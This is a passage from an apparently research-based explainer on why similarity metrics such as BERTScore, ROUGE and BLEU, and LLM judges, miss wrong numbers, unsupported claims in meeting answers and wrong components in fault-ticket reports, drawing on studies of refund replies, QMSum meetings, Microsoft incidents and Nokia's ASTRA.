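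When Huang and colleagues compared changes within one sentence, BERTScore ranked the smallest numerical change above the largest in 92% of cases with random changes and 83% with rule-based ones, such as adding a decimal place or moving a date. When they compared changes in two different sentences, accuracy under the rule-based changes fell to 48%. The second test is harsh because one changed token affects the score more in a short sentence than in a long one, but a team that applies a single pass mark to all its assistant's replies faces the same problem. A version of BERT further trained on financial text did no better.

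Negation can have just as little effect. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) inserts "not" into a long sentence saying that additional funding "may be available" for a grant programme. The cosine between the two versions is 0.98, higher than the 0.96 between two affirmative versions that differ in only two words. This is a single example with one embedding model, SONAR, but it shows how reversing the meaning of a long sentence can barely change the score.

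In longer texts, even many errors may have little effect on these scores. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) used GPT-4o to make every sentence of the reference summaries inaccurate by replacing a few words. ROUGE-L and BERTScore barely fell.

### Why two order numbers get similar vectors

Embedding-based scores can miss a wrong number largely because of how the models are trained. Opitz and Michail explain that developers usually train embedding models contrastively, adjusting them on pairs of texts so that similar texts end up close together and dissimilar ones further apart. Deng and colleagues suggest that this teaches the model to capture the meaning of whole sentences or paragraphs, and that details such as numbers get lost.

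Order numbers are an extreme case because they all appear in the same contexts. Any order number could fill the gap in "your refund for order … was approved". Unless the training data include pairs of sentences that differ only in the number and are treated as dissimilar, training does little to separate them. This helps search by topic, since a question about refunds should lead to the refund policy whichever order the customer mentions.

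BERTScore uses token vectors from models trained mainly to predict hidden words from their context. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the language model inside COMET, which was trained in this way, gives very similar vectors to different numbers and to different rare words, such as names. They also suspect that later training does not easily undo this.

### The narrow range of BERTScore

A score of 0.97 for a wrong number is all the more misleading because unrelated texts don't score near 0. In *Wiki-Talkie*, Fucci, Bacciu and colleagues (2026) had four language models write the next comment in Wikipedia discussions as the editor who had written the real one. They tried five ways of describing the editor to the model, in five languages. Raw BERTScore stayed at about 0.84 to 0.85 throughout.

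After baseline rescaling, which puts random sentence pairs near 0, the scores were close to 0, so the generated comments resembled the real ones hardly more than random text would. A raw BERTScore of 0.84 may therefore indicate almost no similarity. Rescaling also made differences between the set-ups visible, with the best reaching 0.105. The low scores do not mean that the comments were bad, because a discussion can continue in many ways.

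The narrow range has led some developers to leave BERTScore out of their correctness tests. *Proactive Conversational Assistant for Procedural Manual Tasks based on Audio and IMU* (Mahfuz, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Qualcomm assistant that guides users through cooking and furniture assembly. The team computed BERTScore but excluded it from the test because it "does not vary much". They instead accepted a reply if its sentence-vector similarity to the expected one exceeded 0.3, or if a separate model found that it implied the expected one. A reply that gave the wrong time for turning off the soup would probably still score above 0.3.

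The range also affects comparisons with human ratings. In *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025), five law students rated from 1 to 10 how well GPT-4 Turbo's simplified versions of French insurance clauses preserved the legal meaning. BERTScore, converted to a ten-point scale, was higher than the average human rating in 82.22% of the test cases. Beauchemin and colleagues consider such overestimates unacceptable because they let bad simplifications pass.

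The figure needs some caution because the BERTScore model was trained on English, the students agreed only weakly with one another, and the paper mentions no rescaling. If raw scores start at around 8 out of 10 even for unrelated text, they will exceed most lower human ratings regardless of the clause's content. BERTScore's correlation with the ratings was 0.46, the highest apart from the study's own trained metric, so its scores did contain some information about quality.

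### What the repairs achieve

Rescaling spreads the scores out. With a baseline of 0.84, a raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.06 and one of 0.97 becomes 0.81. But if a copied reply with a wrong number scored above a correct paraphrase before rescaling, it still scores higher afterward.

Giving rare words extra weight can increase an order number's influence, but a wrong number may still lower the score only slightly. If the correct number carries a third of the total weight, its similarity to the wrong number is 0.9, and all other tokens match perfectly, recall falls by only 0.033.

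Opitz and Michail tested whether the vectors contain the missing information but cosine similarity weights it badly. They trained a simple model to reweight the dimensions for their task, which raised the average rank correlation with the true distances only from 0.33 to 0.36.

Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET after adding about 61,000 translations with deliberate errors and lowered ratings to its 640,000 training examples. When they lowered the ratings the most, COMET reacted more strongly to several kinds of number and name errors than to wrong nouns, but it still reacted weakly to a single replaced digit. The retrained versions' correlation with human judgments of whole systems changed by no more than 0.006 on average, so a team that looked only at that correlation would have missed both the weakness and the partial improvement.

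*This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes NegBLEURT, a metric trained specifically to be sensitive to negation. On *DEMETR*, it reacted much more strongly than other metrics to negations and antonyms, and it was no less sensitive to other errors than the metric it was based on. Developers can only train a metric this way if they know in advance which errors matter.

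Another approach is a claim-level check, which splits an answer into single claims and compares them with those in the reference. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) took reference answers to 100 questions and produced a faithful paraphrase and four increasingly false versions of each. The check's scores fell as the answers became more false, with a rank correlation of −0.95, where −1 is perfect. Six LLM judges ranged from −0.70 to −0.86, although they were fairly small open models and stronger ones may do better.

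### Exact matching against a record

Identifiers are even simpler to check if the assistant's operator has the record. A program can extract every order number from a reply and compare it with the order number the customer asked about. This check needs no reference answer or pass mark, and a single wrong digit is enough to fail a reply. Huang and colleagues also recommend combining embeddings with an explicit comparison of numbers.

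*ACES* offers some evidence for such combinations. KG-BERTScore, which adds name matching to BERTScore, scored the correct text higher in 69% of the tests on wrong numbers, names and similar errors, compared with 47% for BERTScore alone. Part of the gain may come from comparing the translation with the source sentence instead of a reference, which KG-BERTScore also does.

Exact matching produces false alarms when one value can be written in several ways. Amrhein and Sennrich's number matching wrongly flagged about 3% of the numbers, for example when "3 pm" had correctly become "15:00". Order numbers seldom vary like this, but people's names do, so a program may need a list of accepted forms. The check also covers only the identifier, so a reply with the right order number that wrongly denies the refund would pass. To catch that error, the operator would also have to compare the refund status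 in the reply with the record.

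## Unsupported claims in answers and meeting summaries

Most of what an assistant writes can't be checked against a single field in a record, as an order number can. To find out whether "the team agreed to postpone the launch" is a grounding error, someone has to compare it with the transcript or whatever other evidence the assistant had.

A similarity score is computed only from the answer and the reference answer, so it stays the same whatever the evidence says. Suppose a company shortens its refund period from 90 days to 30 and nobody updates the reference. An answer that still says 90 days keeps its high score, and an answer that follows the new policy page scores lower. Even with an up-to-date reference, a grounding error affects the score only if it makes the two texts differ. The score also doesn't distinguish an invented detail from a correct one that the reference leaves out.

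### Early evidence from news summaries

Summarization researchers measured this weakness before assistants were common. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), people judged whether news articles supported models' one-sentence summaries of them. ROUGE and BERTScore correlated very weakly with these judgments. A repeat of the calculation in *FFCI* (2020) gave Spearman correlations of 0.199 for ROUGE-1 and 0.131 for BERTScore.

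Textual entailment, in which a model estimates whether the article implies the summary, did better, with a correlation between 0.40 and 0.59. Access to the article probably explains much of the advantage, but it is not enough by itself. In the *FFCI* tests, the usual versions of ROUGE and BERTScore still correlated weakly with the judgments when they compared the summary with the article's sentences instead of the reference.

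The result does not hold for every kind of summary. *FREDSum* (2023), a paper on a collection of French political debates with summaries, reports a Pearson correlation of 0.64 with human ratings of faithfulness for both ROUGE-L and BERTScore. Both scores correlated slightly better (0.69) with how informative the summaries were. They may have been measuring general quality, since a poor summary is often both uninformative and wrong. If so, they would help rank summaries of very uneven quality but would be much less useful for finding a single false statement in a good summary.

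### When ROUGE decides which answers are wrong

Researchers also use similarity scores to label data, and errors in the labels distort later results. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines this problem in tests of hallucination detectors, programs that estimate whether a language model's answer is wrong, for instance from the model's uncertainty. To test a detector, researchers have to know which answers are wrong. Many had used ROUGE to decide this, commonly counting an answer as a hallucination if its ROUGE-L F1 was below 0.3.

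In the study, two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered about 11,600 questions from three public collections. The study labelled the answers once with the ROUGE rule and once with an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, which compared each answer with the reference. The models answered from memory, without documents, so their errors are factual errors, not grounding errors in the strict sense.

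The table shows the AUROC of four detectors on Mistral's answers to questions people typed into Google. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Tested on ROUGE labels | Tested on LLM-judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how unlikely the model found its own words) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
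| EigenScore (consistency of the model's internal states across repeated answers) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Semantic entropy (variation in meaning across repeated answers) | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |

Perplexity looked like a good detector under ROUGE but was little better than guessing under the judge. The reported fall of 45.9% is relative to the lower figure; relative to the higher one, it is about 31%. The effect was much smaller for Llama, whose average result for perplexity rose slightly, from 0.715 to 0.725.

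The last row of the table largely explains the results. Under the ROUGE labels, answer length was a better detector than any of the three methods above it, because ROUGE penalises length. When asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model answered, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference is "1813", so only one of the answer's 12 words matches. The F1 is 2/(1 + 12), or 0.15, and the rule labels a correct answer as a hallucination. With a one-word reference, this happens to every answer of more than five words. The rule can also pass a wrong answer. For a question about the number of episodes in a television season, the reference was "24 episodes" and the model answered "23 episodes", which has an F1 of 0.5 because half the words match.

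Only 7.8% of Mistral's answers to the Google questions were correct by the ROUGE rule, compared with 39.0% according to the judge. When the researchers added five examples of short answers to the prompt, the share that passed the ROUGE rule rose to 20.9%, while the judge's figure fell slightly, to 35.8%. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from the format. In the tests of detectors, repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times also raised AUROC under the ROUGE labels, from 0.852 to 0.964, although the answers contained nothing new.

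Wrong answers also tended to be longer under the judge's labels, so a detector that mostly measures length will have some success. ROUGE makes such a detector look far better than it is. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral.

All this depends on the judge's labels being better than ROUGE's. To check the labels, three people assessed 200 of Mistral's answers. The judge's agreement with the human assessments was 0.72, and ROUGE's was 0.14. However, the researchers chose answers on which the judge and ROUGE disagreed, so the figures support the judge in disputed cases but exaggerate the gap over all answers.

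ROUGE also worked better for ranking answers than for passing or failing them. Without the fixed threshold of 0.3, it separated the answers the judge marked right from those it marked wrong with an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral. BERTScore, a newer kind of score, did worse on these short factual answers, at 0.77 and 0.73. Much of ROUGE's error seems to have come from applying one threshold to answers of very different lengths.

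### Comparing the answer with its source

An obvious repair is to leave out the reference and measure how close the answer is to the evidence. This is possible in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a program first searches for relevant documents and a language model then writes an answer from them. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested detectors of this kind. The simplest one turns the answer *y* and each retrieved document *d* into vectors and computes

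$$S(y) = 1 - \max_{d} \cos\big(e(y), e(d)\big)$$

where *e* is the embedding model. A high value means that the answer is far from every document. The main detector averages this value with two others, one from an entailment model and one from comparisons of single tokens.

Sinha set the threshold low enough to catch about 95% of the hallucinations in each test set, then counted how many faithful answers the detector also flagged.

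| Test set | Source of the errors | Faithful answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 0% |
| WikiBio | Biographies by GPT-3 | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Answers and summaries by several models | 88% |
| HaluEval | Answers by ChatGPT | 100% |

The detector separated swapped answers perfectly but was useless on HaluEval, where its average value was 0.332 for hallucinations and 0.302 for faithful answers. Even when set to catch 80% of hallucinations instead of the more demanding 95%, it wrongly flagged 90% of the faithful answers in HaluEval. A swapped answer is usually about something else, while a model's own error stays on the document's topic and uses much of its vocabulary. A team that tests its detector on swapped answers could therefore get a perfect result and still have a detector that is almost useless in deployment.

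The other figures are less certain. The one for RAGTruth comes from only 65 examples labelled faithful. According to *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), a second round of annotation on 408 RAGTruth examples raised the number of marked hallucinations from 86 to 865, so some of the supposed false alarms could be real errors that the first annotators missed. In WikiBio, 92% of the texts contain hallucinations, which leaves at most about 20 faithful ones.

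As an LLM judge on HaluEval, GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged 7% of the faithful answers but caught only 67% of the hallucinations. Sinha estimates that the embedding-based detector would wrongly flag about 78% of the faithful answers at the same catch rate. The judge is clearly better, but not good enough to rely on alone. If 50 of 1,000 answers contained a hallucination, it would miss about 16 of those 50 and wrongly flag about 67 faithful answers. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and current judges probably do better.

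### A search for a meeting assistant's errors

Meeting assistants answer questions about a transcript, such as who promised to do what. Colleagues who missed the meeting may treat the answer as a record of it. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, describes a system that searches for grounding errors in such answers. The system learns from each round which kinds of question cause errors, because a fixed list may contain few questions that are difficult for a given assistant.

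The transcripts came from 20 meetings in *QMSum* (2021), a public collection that covers product design, academic research and parliamentary sessions. In a review for the *QMSum* paper, students examined 100 summaries by the models of the time and found that 74% contained facts inconsistent with the meeting. *QMSum* also notes that ROUGE cannot reflect this kind of inconsistency.

Each round of the search has five steps:

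1. A planner, which never receives the transcript, studies the results so far and chooses what to test, such as who made a remark or which event came first.
2. A generator reads the transcript and writes ten questions that a participant might naturally ask.
3. A filter removes questions that the transcript can't answer or that sound like an exam.
4. The assistant answers the remaining questions.
5. An LLM judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the transcript and for completeness. A score of 3 or lower on either counts as a finding.

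The judge receives only the transcript, the question and the answer, so the planner's expectations can't influence it. The search runs for up to 20 rounds per transcript. To balance productive kinds of question against neglected ones, the system gives each kind *d* a priority:

$$\text{priority}(d) = \hat{\mu}_d + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{k_d}}$$

Here *N* is the number of questions so far, *k*_*d* is the number of kind *d*, and *μ̂*_*d* is the share of those that exposed a failure, counting each near miss as half a failure. After 100 questions, a kind with one failure in 4 attempts has a priority of 1.32, and a kind with 8 failures in 40 attempts has a priority of 0.54. The system therefore favours the kind it has hardly tried, although the failure rates are similar (25% and 20%).

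On five transcripts, the full search produced findings for 7.1% of questions, compared with 2.9% when a random choice replaced the planner. Removing the priority formula lowered the rate to 6.2%, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Over all 20 transcripts, the rate was 5.2% for GPT-5.2-chat, 10.1% for GPT-4.1 and 15.3% for GPT-4.1-mini. These are not estimates of how often users get a bad answer, because the search concentrates on difficult questions. The 1,049 findings fell into eight categories, apart from one that fitted none:

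| Category | Share | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident paraphrase | 27.3% | Turns a vague remark into a definite statement |
| Unjustified quantification | 16.9% | Gives a count or a "complete" list that the transcript doesn't support |
| Speaker misattribution | 16.0% | Assigns a remark to the wrong person |
| Overstated finality | 13.4% | Presents a tentative discussion as a decision |
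| Fabricated action items | 10.4% | Invents a task, an owner or a deadline |
| False order of events | 8.6% | Gets wrong who spoke first or when something happened |
| Mischaracterised intent | 4.0% | Supplies a reason the speaker didn't give |
| Unsupported list of participants | 3.3% | Names or counts the people in a discussion without support |

In most of these errors, the topic came up in the meeting, but the assistant got the speaker, the certainty or the sequence wrong. Fabricated action items made up 15.8% of the findings for GPT-5.2-chat and 9.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Because GPT-4.1-mini failed about three times as often overall, it still fabricated action items more often, on roughly 1.5% of questions compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.2-chat.

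The judge also makes mistakes. In one test, Khairy and colleagues put a single factual error into each of 239 good answers. The judge caught 93 of 95 swapped speakers but only 44 of 56 changed numbers, so it has some of the same weakness with numbers as embedding-based scores. In another test, on 90 answers of controlled quality, three other LLM judges confirmed 85% of the failures it flagged. Two-thirds of those 90 answers were weak or damaged on purpose, whereas most answers in the search are good. If the judge wrongly flagged just 2% of good answers, more than a third of the findings for GPT-5.2-chat would be false alarms. The category shares are probably better treated as rough estimates than as exact figures.

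### Would similarity scores catch these errors?

Suppose the reference answer is "the team considered a rubber case for the remote control to keep the cost down", and the assistant writes "chose" instead of "considered". This turns an idea into a decision, and someone may order the cases as a result. The two sentences share 14 of 15 words in the same order, which gives a ROUGE-L F1 of 0.93 and a BLEU-4 of 0.82. As with the refund replies, a correct answer worded differently would score far lower. Naming the wrong speaker would change the text just as little.

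Khairy and colleagues did not compute similarity scores for the assistants' answers, so the claim that these scores would miss many of the 1,049 findings is an inference from how the scores work and from examples like this one. The inference is strongest for errors that change a word or two. It is weaker for invented action items, which add a whole sentence and should lower overlap precision, and for the findings that are omissions, which should lower recall.

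An earlier study of *QMSum* meetings supports this distinction. In *What's under the hood*, Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues (2024) had four graduate students mark errors in generated meeting summaries and correlated the errors with automatic scores. A negative correlation means the score falls when the error is present, as it should. The table shows the results for one of their models.

| | Missing information | Wrong references (such as the wrong speaker) | Hallucination |
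|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | −0.40 | −0.07 | 0.05 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.29 | −0.04 | 0.02 |
| BLEU | −0.20 | −0.09 | 0.32 |
| BERTScore | −0.16 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

ROUGE-1 was sensitive to missing information, but none of the four scores fell noticeably when a summary contained a hallucination or named the wrong person. But with 35 summaries, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.05 runs from about −0.29 to 0.38, so a moderate correlation is still possible. The summaries also came from an older model that made cruder errors. ROUGE may still help a team check whether its summaries leave things out.

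### Checking claims one at a time

A claim-level check can also compare an answer's claims with the evidence instead of a reference answer. FActScore, from 2023, made this approach well known, and RAGAS, a popular toolkit for testing RAG systems, applies it to an assistant's retrieved documents. A language model extracts the claims and decides for each whether the evidence supports it. The score is

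$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{number of supported claims}}{\text{number of claims in the answer}}$$

The answer "Anna proposed a rubber case, Ben worried about the price, the team chose rubber, and Carla will order samples" contains four claims. If the transcript supports all except the choice of rubber, the score is 0.75, and readers can see which claim failed. The score doesn't depend on the answer's wording, and nobody has to write a reference answer. Some developers also use such scores as rewards when they train a model.

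The score is still an average, so four more correct but trivial claims would raise it to 0.88 without removing the false decision. For answers that people will act on, a safer option is a binary check that fails the answer if any claim lacks support. The formula also ignores omissions, so an assistant could get a perfect score by making one supported statement. When Khairy and colleagues had their judge score faithfulness but not completeness, the share of questions with findings dropped from 7.1% to 5.2%.

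A more basic limit is that the evidence can be wrong. If a manager misstates the budget in a meeting and the assistant repeats the figure, a claim-level check will pass it. *GroUSE* (Muller, Loison and colleagues, 2024) deliberately includes some tests in which the documents contain absurd information and an answer that quotes it accurately should get full marks. The grader is meant to judge only whether the documents support the answer, without using its own knowledge, so someone else has to check that the documents are correct.

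### Testing the graders

*GroUSE* is a set of 144 small tests for graders of answers that should rely on given documents. Muller and colleagues took nine questions and wrote 16 cases for each, with slightly different documents and answers. For example, the answer in one case leaves out a relevant fact, another distorts a source, and a third wrongly states that the documents contain no answer. The right grade for each case is known in advance, so the tests show which kinds of error a grader misses.

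Muller and colleagues first tried two toolkits, RAGAS and DeepEval, both with GPT-4 as the underlying model, and both failed many of the tests. In one test, an answer about Pluto and Neptune contained some irrelevant but well-supported facts. Its faithfulness score should have been 1, but RAGAS gave it 0.75. The two toolkits define faithfulness in much the same way but got quite different results, which they attribute to the wording of the toolkits' prompts.

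RAGAS also uses embedding similarity for one of its measures. To judge whether an answer is relevant, a model writes questions that the answer would fit, and the program computes their cosine similarity to the user's question. An answer about the dome of the Pantheon scored 0.72 instead of 1, even though every statement in it was relevant.

With new prompts by Muller and colleagues, GPT-4 passed 95% of the tests, close to the 96% for people. The best open model without extra training, Llama 3 70B, passed 79%. Prometheus 2, a family of open models trained as graders, did much worse. On completeness, its larger version's grades correlated better with GPT-4's than did those of Mixtral 8x7B, the general model it was built from (0.62 against 0.43), but it passed only 25% of the tests, while Mixtral passed 61%. Part of the reason may be that Prometheus 2 learned to grade from 1 to 5, while some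 of the tests call for a yes or no, or for no grade at all. Still, a good correlation can hide specific failures in an LLM judge, as it can in BLEU.

These models are now old, and the tests mostly cover extreme cases with sources from Wikipedia, so the pass rates are weak evidence of how current judges perform. But a team could easily copy the method by writing a few dozen such cases from its own assistant's errors and running them whenever it changes the judge's model or prompt.

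### A combined score for short answers

LLM judges cost money and take time, and cheaper scores are not always worse. Kendre, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SMILE*, a study from Salesforce, combine exact wording and embedding similarity in a score for short factual answers. First, a small language model expands the reference into a sentence, so that "8" becomes "The conversion rate of an event is 8". This reduces the mismatch in length that caused so much trouble with ROUGE. The program then computes two parts:

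- The meaning score *s*ₘ is the cosine similarity between the answer and the expanded reference, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
- The keyword score *s*ₖ is the average of two values. One is 1 if the original reference occurs in the answer and 0 if not. The other is the highest embedding similarity between the reference and any phrase in the answer.

Apart from a constant factor, the combined score is

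$$\text{SMILE} = w\, s_m + (1 - w)\, s_k$$

with *w* = 0.3 in the main experiments. Four of the researchers graded 225 answers to questions about texts, images and videos. The average correlation with their grades was 0.79 for SMILE and 0.78 for GPT-4o as a judge when both used the expanded references. With the original references, the figures were 0.76 and 0.68, compared with 0.44 for ROUGE-L and 0.38 for BERTScore. On a separate set of about 10,000 answers, SMILE had 0.816 and GPT-4o 0.821. Grading one version of a video model with GPT-4o cost about $12, while SMILE had no such fee.

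This is a fair objection to the view that only a language model can grade answers. The exact match also gives SMILE some protection against wrong identifiers. Under its formula, an answer without the reference string can score at most 0.65, however similar its vectors are, while an answer with the string scores at least 0.70. The weakness is that "the conversion rate is not 8" also scores at least 0.70, because it contains the "8".

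Kendre and colleagues tested SMILE only on short factual questions, and they note that it never uses the context the assistant answered from. It suits questions with one short, known answer, such as an opening time or a part number. A paragraph about what a meeting decided can rarely be checked against a single string, and a grader needs the transcript.

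## Fault tickets: clear reports that name the wrong component

Engineers who run a cloud service or a phone network open a ticket for each fault. They look for the root cause (the component or change that started the fault), then record the cause and the fix. Several companies have tried using language models to draft this record from the ticket, and the engineers' own record of a solved fault can serve as the reference answer. A draft with the wrong component identifier can send an engineer to inspect equipment that works.

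### Microsoft's cloud incidents

Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models*, used 44,340 incidents from 1,759 Microsoft services. They fine-tuned six models (trained them further) on past incidents. Each model then received the title and first summary of a new incident and wrote a root cause or a mitigation step, which is an action that limits the damage. The tests covered 2,621 root causes and 1,780 mitigation steps.

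The researchers also interviewed 25 engineers about recent incidents the engineers had resolved. These incident owners rated the models' suggestions from 1 to 5 for correctness and readability. They knew the true cause, so they could recognise a wrong answer even if it was well written.

In the table, BLEU-4 and BERTScore run from 0 to 100, and "correct" is the owners' average rating for correctness.

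| Model | Root cause: BLEU-4 | BERTScore | Correct | Mitigation: BLEU-4 | BERTScore | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 4.21 | 85.38 | 1.56 | 4.44 | 86.33 | 1.60 |
| CodeBERT | 3.38 | 84.88 | 1.72 | 6.02 | 86.83 | 1.52 |
| Curie | 3.40 | 84.90 | 2.40 | 5.47 | 85.65 | 2.28 |
| Codex | 3.44 | 84.85 | 2.40 | 5.53 | 85.68 | 2.28 |
| Davinci | 3.34 | 83.13 | 2.88 | 5.54 | 85.72 | 3.04 |
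| Code-davinci-002 | 4.24 | 85.42 | 2.56 | 6.76 | 86.17 | 3.16 |

The scores differ most from the owners' ratings for RoBERTa and CodeBERT, two small models of an older type. For mitigation steps, they have the highest BERTScores and the lowest correctness ratings. CodeBERT produced only two different texts for all 1,780 incidents, yet came first on BERTScore and second on BLEU-4. The older models relied on stock phrases such as "fix deployed to all regions", which resemble many references but don't help an engineer much.

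The interview method inflates the gap, however. Owners picked and rated the best of five suggestions from each of the four OpenAI models, while each older model supplied only one. Comparing only the OpenAI models is fairer, and the results are mixed. For mitigation steps, BLEU-4 and BERTScore both rank the four as the owners did, apart from a tie. For root causes, Davinci has the lowest score of the four on both measures but the highest correctness rating. With only 25 raters, its 0.32 lead over Code-davinci-002 in that rating could be chance.

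Ahmed and colleagues also correlated three overlap scores with the ratings and got values from −0.42 to 0.62, too wide a range to support a conclusion from so few cases. They still consider the scores useful for comparing models in different settings, but think experts have to assess how good the suggestions are.

Readability was a poor guide to correctness too. The root causes RoBERTa suggested had a median readability of 5 and a median correctness of 1. One engineer worried mainly that a wrong suggestion could make an investigation take longer.

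### ASTRA's reports on telecom faults

The gap between readable and correct is also wide in much longer reports by a newer system. Javaji, Trabelsi and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, describe a system from Nokia Bell Labs that analyses faults in mobile network equipment. It divides the work among several agents, which are language models with their own instructions and sources:

1. One agent searches about 130,000 past tickets and selects up to five that resemble the new one.
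2. A second agent works on the equipment's logs, which can run to hundreds of thousands of lines. A program first cuts them down to 2,000 lines at most.
3. A third agent looks up alarms, settings and known problems in the technical documentation.
4. The system turns the agents' findings into single claims, attaches a quoted passage to each, and marks the claim as verified or unverified.
5. A language model writes a report with two parts, one on the cause of the fault and one on the fix.
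6. An LLM judge inside the system scores the draft. If any score is 3 or lower out of 5, the system puts further questions to the agents and revises the report, for up to five rounds.

The researchers tested ASTRA on 987 real tickets. For this they used a second LLM judge, which had the engineers' fault analysis and debugging notes for comparison. It scored each finished report from 0 to 5 on five points:

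| Score | What it measures | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Structure and ease of reading | 4.94 |
| Relevance | Focus on this ticket | 4.88 |
| Completeness | Coverage of symptom, cause, fix and verification or prevention | 4.37 |
| Technical depth | Specific details such as error codes and settings | 3.83 |
| Accuracy | Agreement with the engineers on the fault and its cause | 2.63 |
| **Overall** | Average of the five | **4.13** |

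### How the average hides the wrong diagnoses

The overall score gives each of the five points the same weight:

$$\frac{4.94 + 4.88 + 4.37 + 3.83 + 2.63}{5} = \frac{20.65}{5} = 4.13$$

Without accuracy, the average would be 4.51. If every report scored 0 for accuracy and the other scores stayed the same, the overall average would still be 3.60. Javaji and colleagues treat a score of 3 as useful in practice, so a system that never found the right fault could still average above that.

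The overall score was at least 3 for 98.4% of reports, but accuracy was at least 3 for only 59.9%, so at least 380 of the 987 reports had an acceptable average despite an accuracy score of 2 or less. The average can also rank two reports in the wrong order. A report that scores 1 on accuracy and 5 on everything else averages 4.2, while one that scores 5 on accuracy and 4, 4, 4 and 3 on the rest averages 4.0.

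Even 59.9% is generous, because the judge's instructions require an accuracy score of at least 3 for any report with the right symptom and the right family of components, even if it gets the mechanism wrong. Nearly half of all reports (48.2%) scored exactly 3. Only 11.7% scored 4 or 5, which requires giving the same cause as the engineers or one that differs only in minor ways.

Of the 396 reports with an accuracy of 2 or less, 271 named a plausible but incorrect component, usually a related one in the same product area. Another common error, in 108 reports, was a component or subsystem that was clearly wrong. Fewer than 3% of the 396 contained fabricated technical details. (A report could fall into more than one category.)

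The low rate of fabrication suggests that quoting evidence helped, but real evidence can still lead to the wrong diagnosis. For example, a log might contain an error message from a radio unit that failed only because its power supply had failed first. A claim-level check would pass the claim that the radio unit reported an error, because the message is in the log, but replacing the radio unit would not fix the fault.

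ASTRA sometimes lacks the evidence needed to identify a fault. Its accuracy was lowest for hardware faults, at 2.03, and it has no access to sensor readings or test results from the circuit boards. Readers can't easily tell from the writing when a diagnosis is wrong, since accuracy correlated at only 0.22 with clarity and 0.15 with technical depth. The correlation with clarity is hard to interpret, though, because nearly every report got full marks for clarity.

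### Right symptom, wrong cause

Javaji and colleagues report no BLEU, ROUGE or embedding scores for ASTRA, so the claim that these scores would miss the wrong components is an inference. A report on the right product area shares the symptom, the alarm and much of the technical vocabulary with the reference. The faulty component's name is a small share of the text, and embedding-based scores change little when a name changes.

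The length of the reports makes the effect even smaller. ASTRA's instructions call for two sections of 300 to 600 words each, while the engineers' analyses are often brief. If a 900-word report contains every word of a 100-word reference in the same order, its ROUGE-L F1 is 2 × 100/(100 + 900), or 0.200. If the report gets a two-word component name wrong, the score drops to 0.196. Both scores are low, and differences in wording would easily outweigh the gap between them.

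In *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 public incident reports from five cloud-based systems and had eight language models predict causes and mitigation steps. In one incident at Google, customers could not attach files to their support requests. Google's engineers had traced the problem to a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. A model's prediction correctly described the failed uploads but blamed an unspecified "backend service, API, or database".

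Tran and colleagues explain that engineers often describe a cause as "A due to B", where A is the symptom. A model can copy A from the incident summary and still get B wrong. By the ROUGE-L formula given earlier, the wrong prediction scores 0.26, while the correct answer "a bad load balancer configuration broke file uploads" would score only 0.19. Without examples, none of the eight models averaged more than 0.17 on any of the five systems. The paper attributes high BLEU-4 scores to the same pattern, but in this example the predicted cause shares no more than two consecutive words with the reference, so its BLEU-4 is 0 without smoothing.

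The scores were more useful for ranking models. Annotators checked 125 mitigation predictions from each of three models and accepted 49 from GPT-4.1, 28 from Qwen3-32B and 20 from a version of DeepSeek-R1. The overlap score METEOR ranked the three in that order on all five systems.

The closest comparison comes from *TeleDoCTR* (Trabelsi and Uzunalioglu, 2026), an earlier study by two of ASTRA's researchers that also used Nokia tickets. It tested two ways of writing fault analyses for 1,000 tickets. In the first, a model fine-tuned on past tickets wrote 25 reports, and a ranking program chose one. In the second, the same model without fine-tuning received similar past tickets and answered follow-up questions before writing its final report.

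The fine-tuned system had the higher ROUGE-L (0.309 against 0.284) and a slightly higher BERTScore (0.848 against 0.845). An LLM judge rated the other system more accurate, at 3.33 out of 5 against 2.56. Trabelsi and Uzunalioglu attribute the difference largely to the root cause, which in these reports is a short label from a list of 88. A wrong label greatly lowered the judge's score but hardly changed the whole report's similarity to the reference.

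This is good evidence that similarity scores and a judge can rank systems differently, but weaker evidence that the judge was right. The judge was a Llama model, and both systems were built on one. Fine-tuning had changed the first system's style, so the judge may have ranked the second higher partly because its style was closer to the judge's own. Counting correct labels would avoid this problem.

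*GALA* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often systems identified the correct component, using 90 faults that researchers had deliberately caused in a demonstration online shop. Its system, GALA+, ranked the faulty pod (a small unit of running software) first in 74% of cases, compared with 14% for BARO, a statistical method. Yet reports from GALA+ had the same ROUGE-L score, 0.13, as reports from BARO combined with a language model. BERTScore, cosine similarity and METEOR were higher for GALA+, so the result is stronger evidence against ROUGE-L than against similarity scores in general.

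### More rounds of revision

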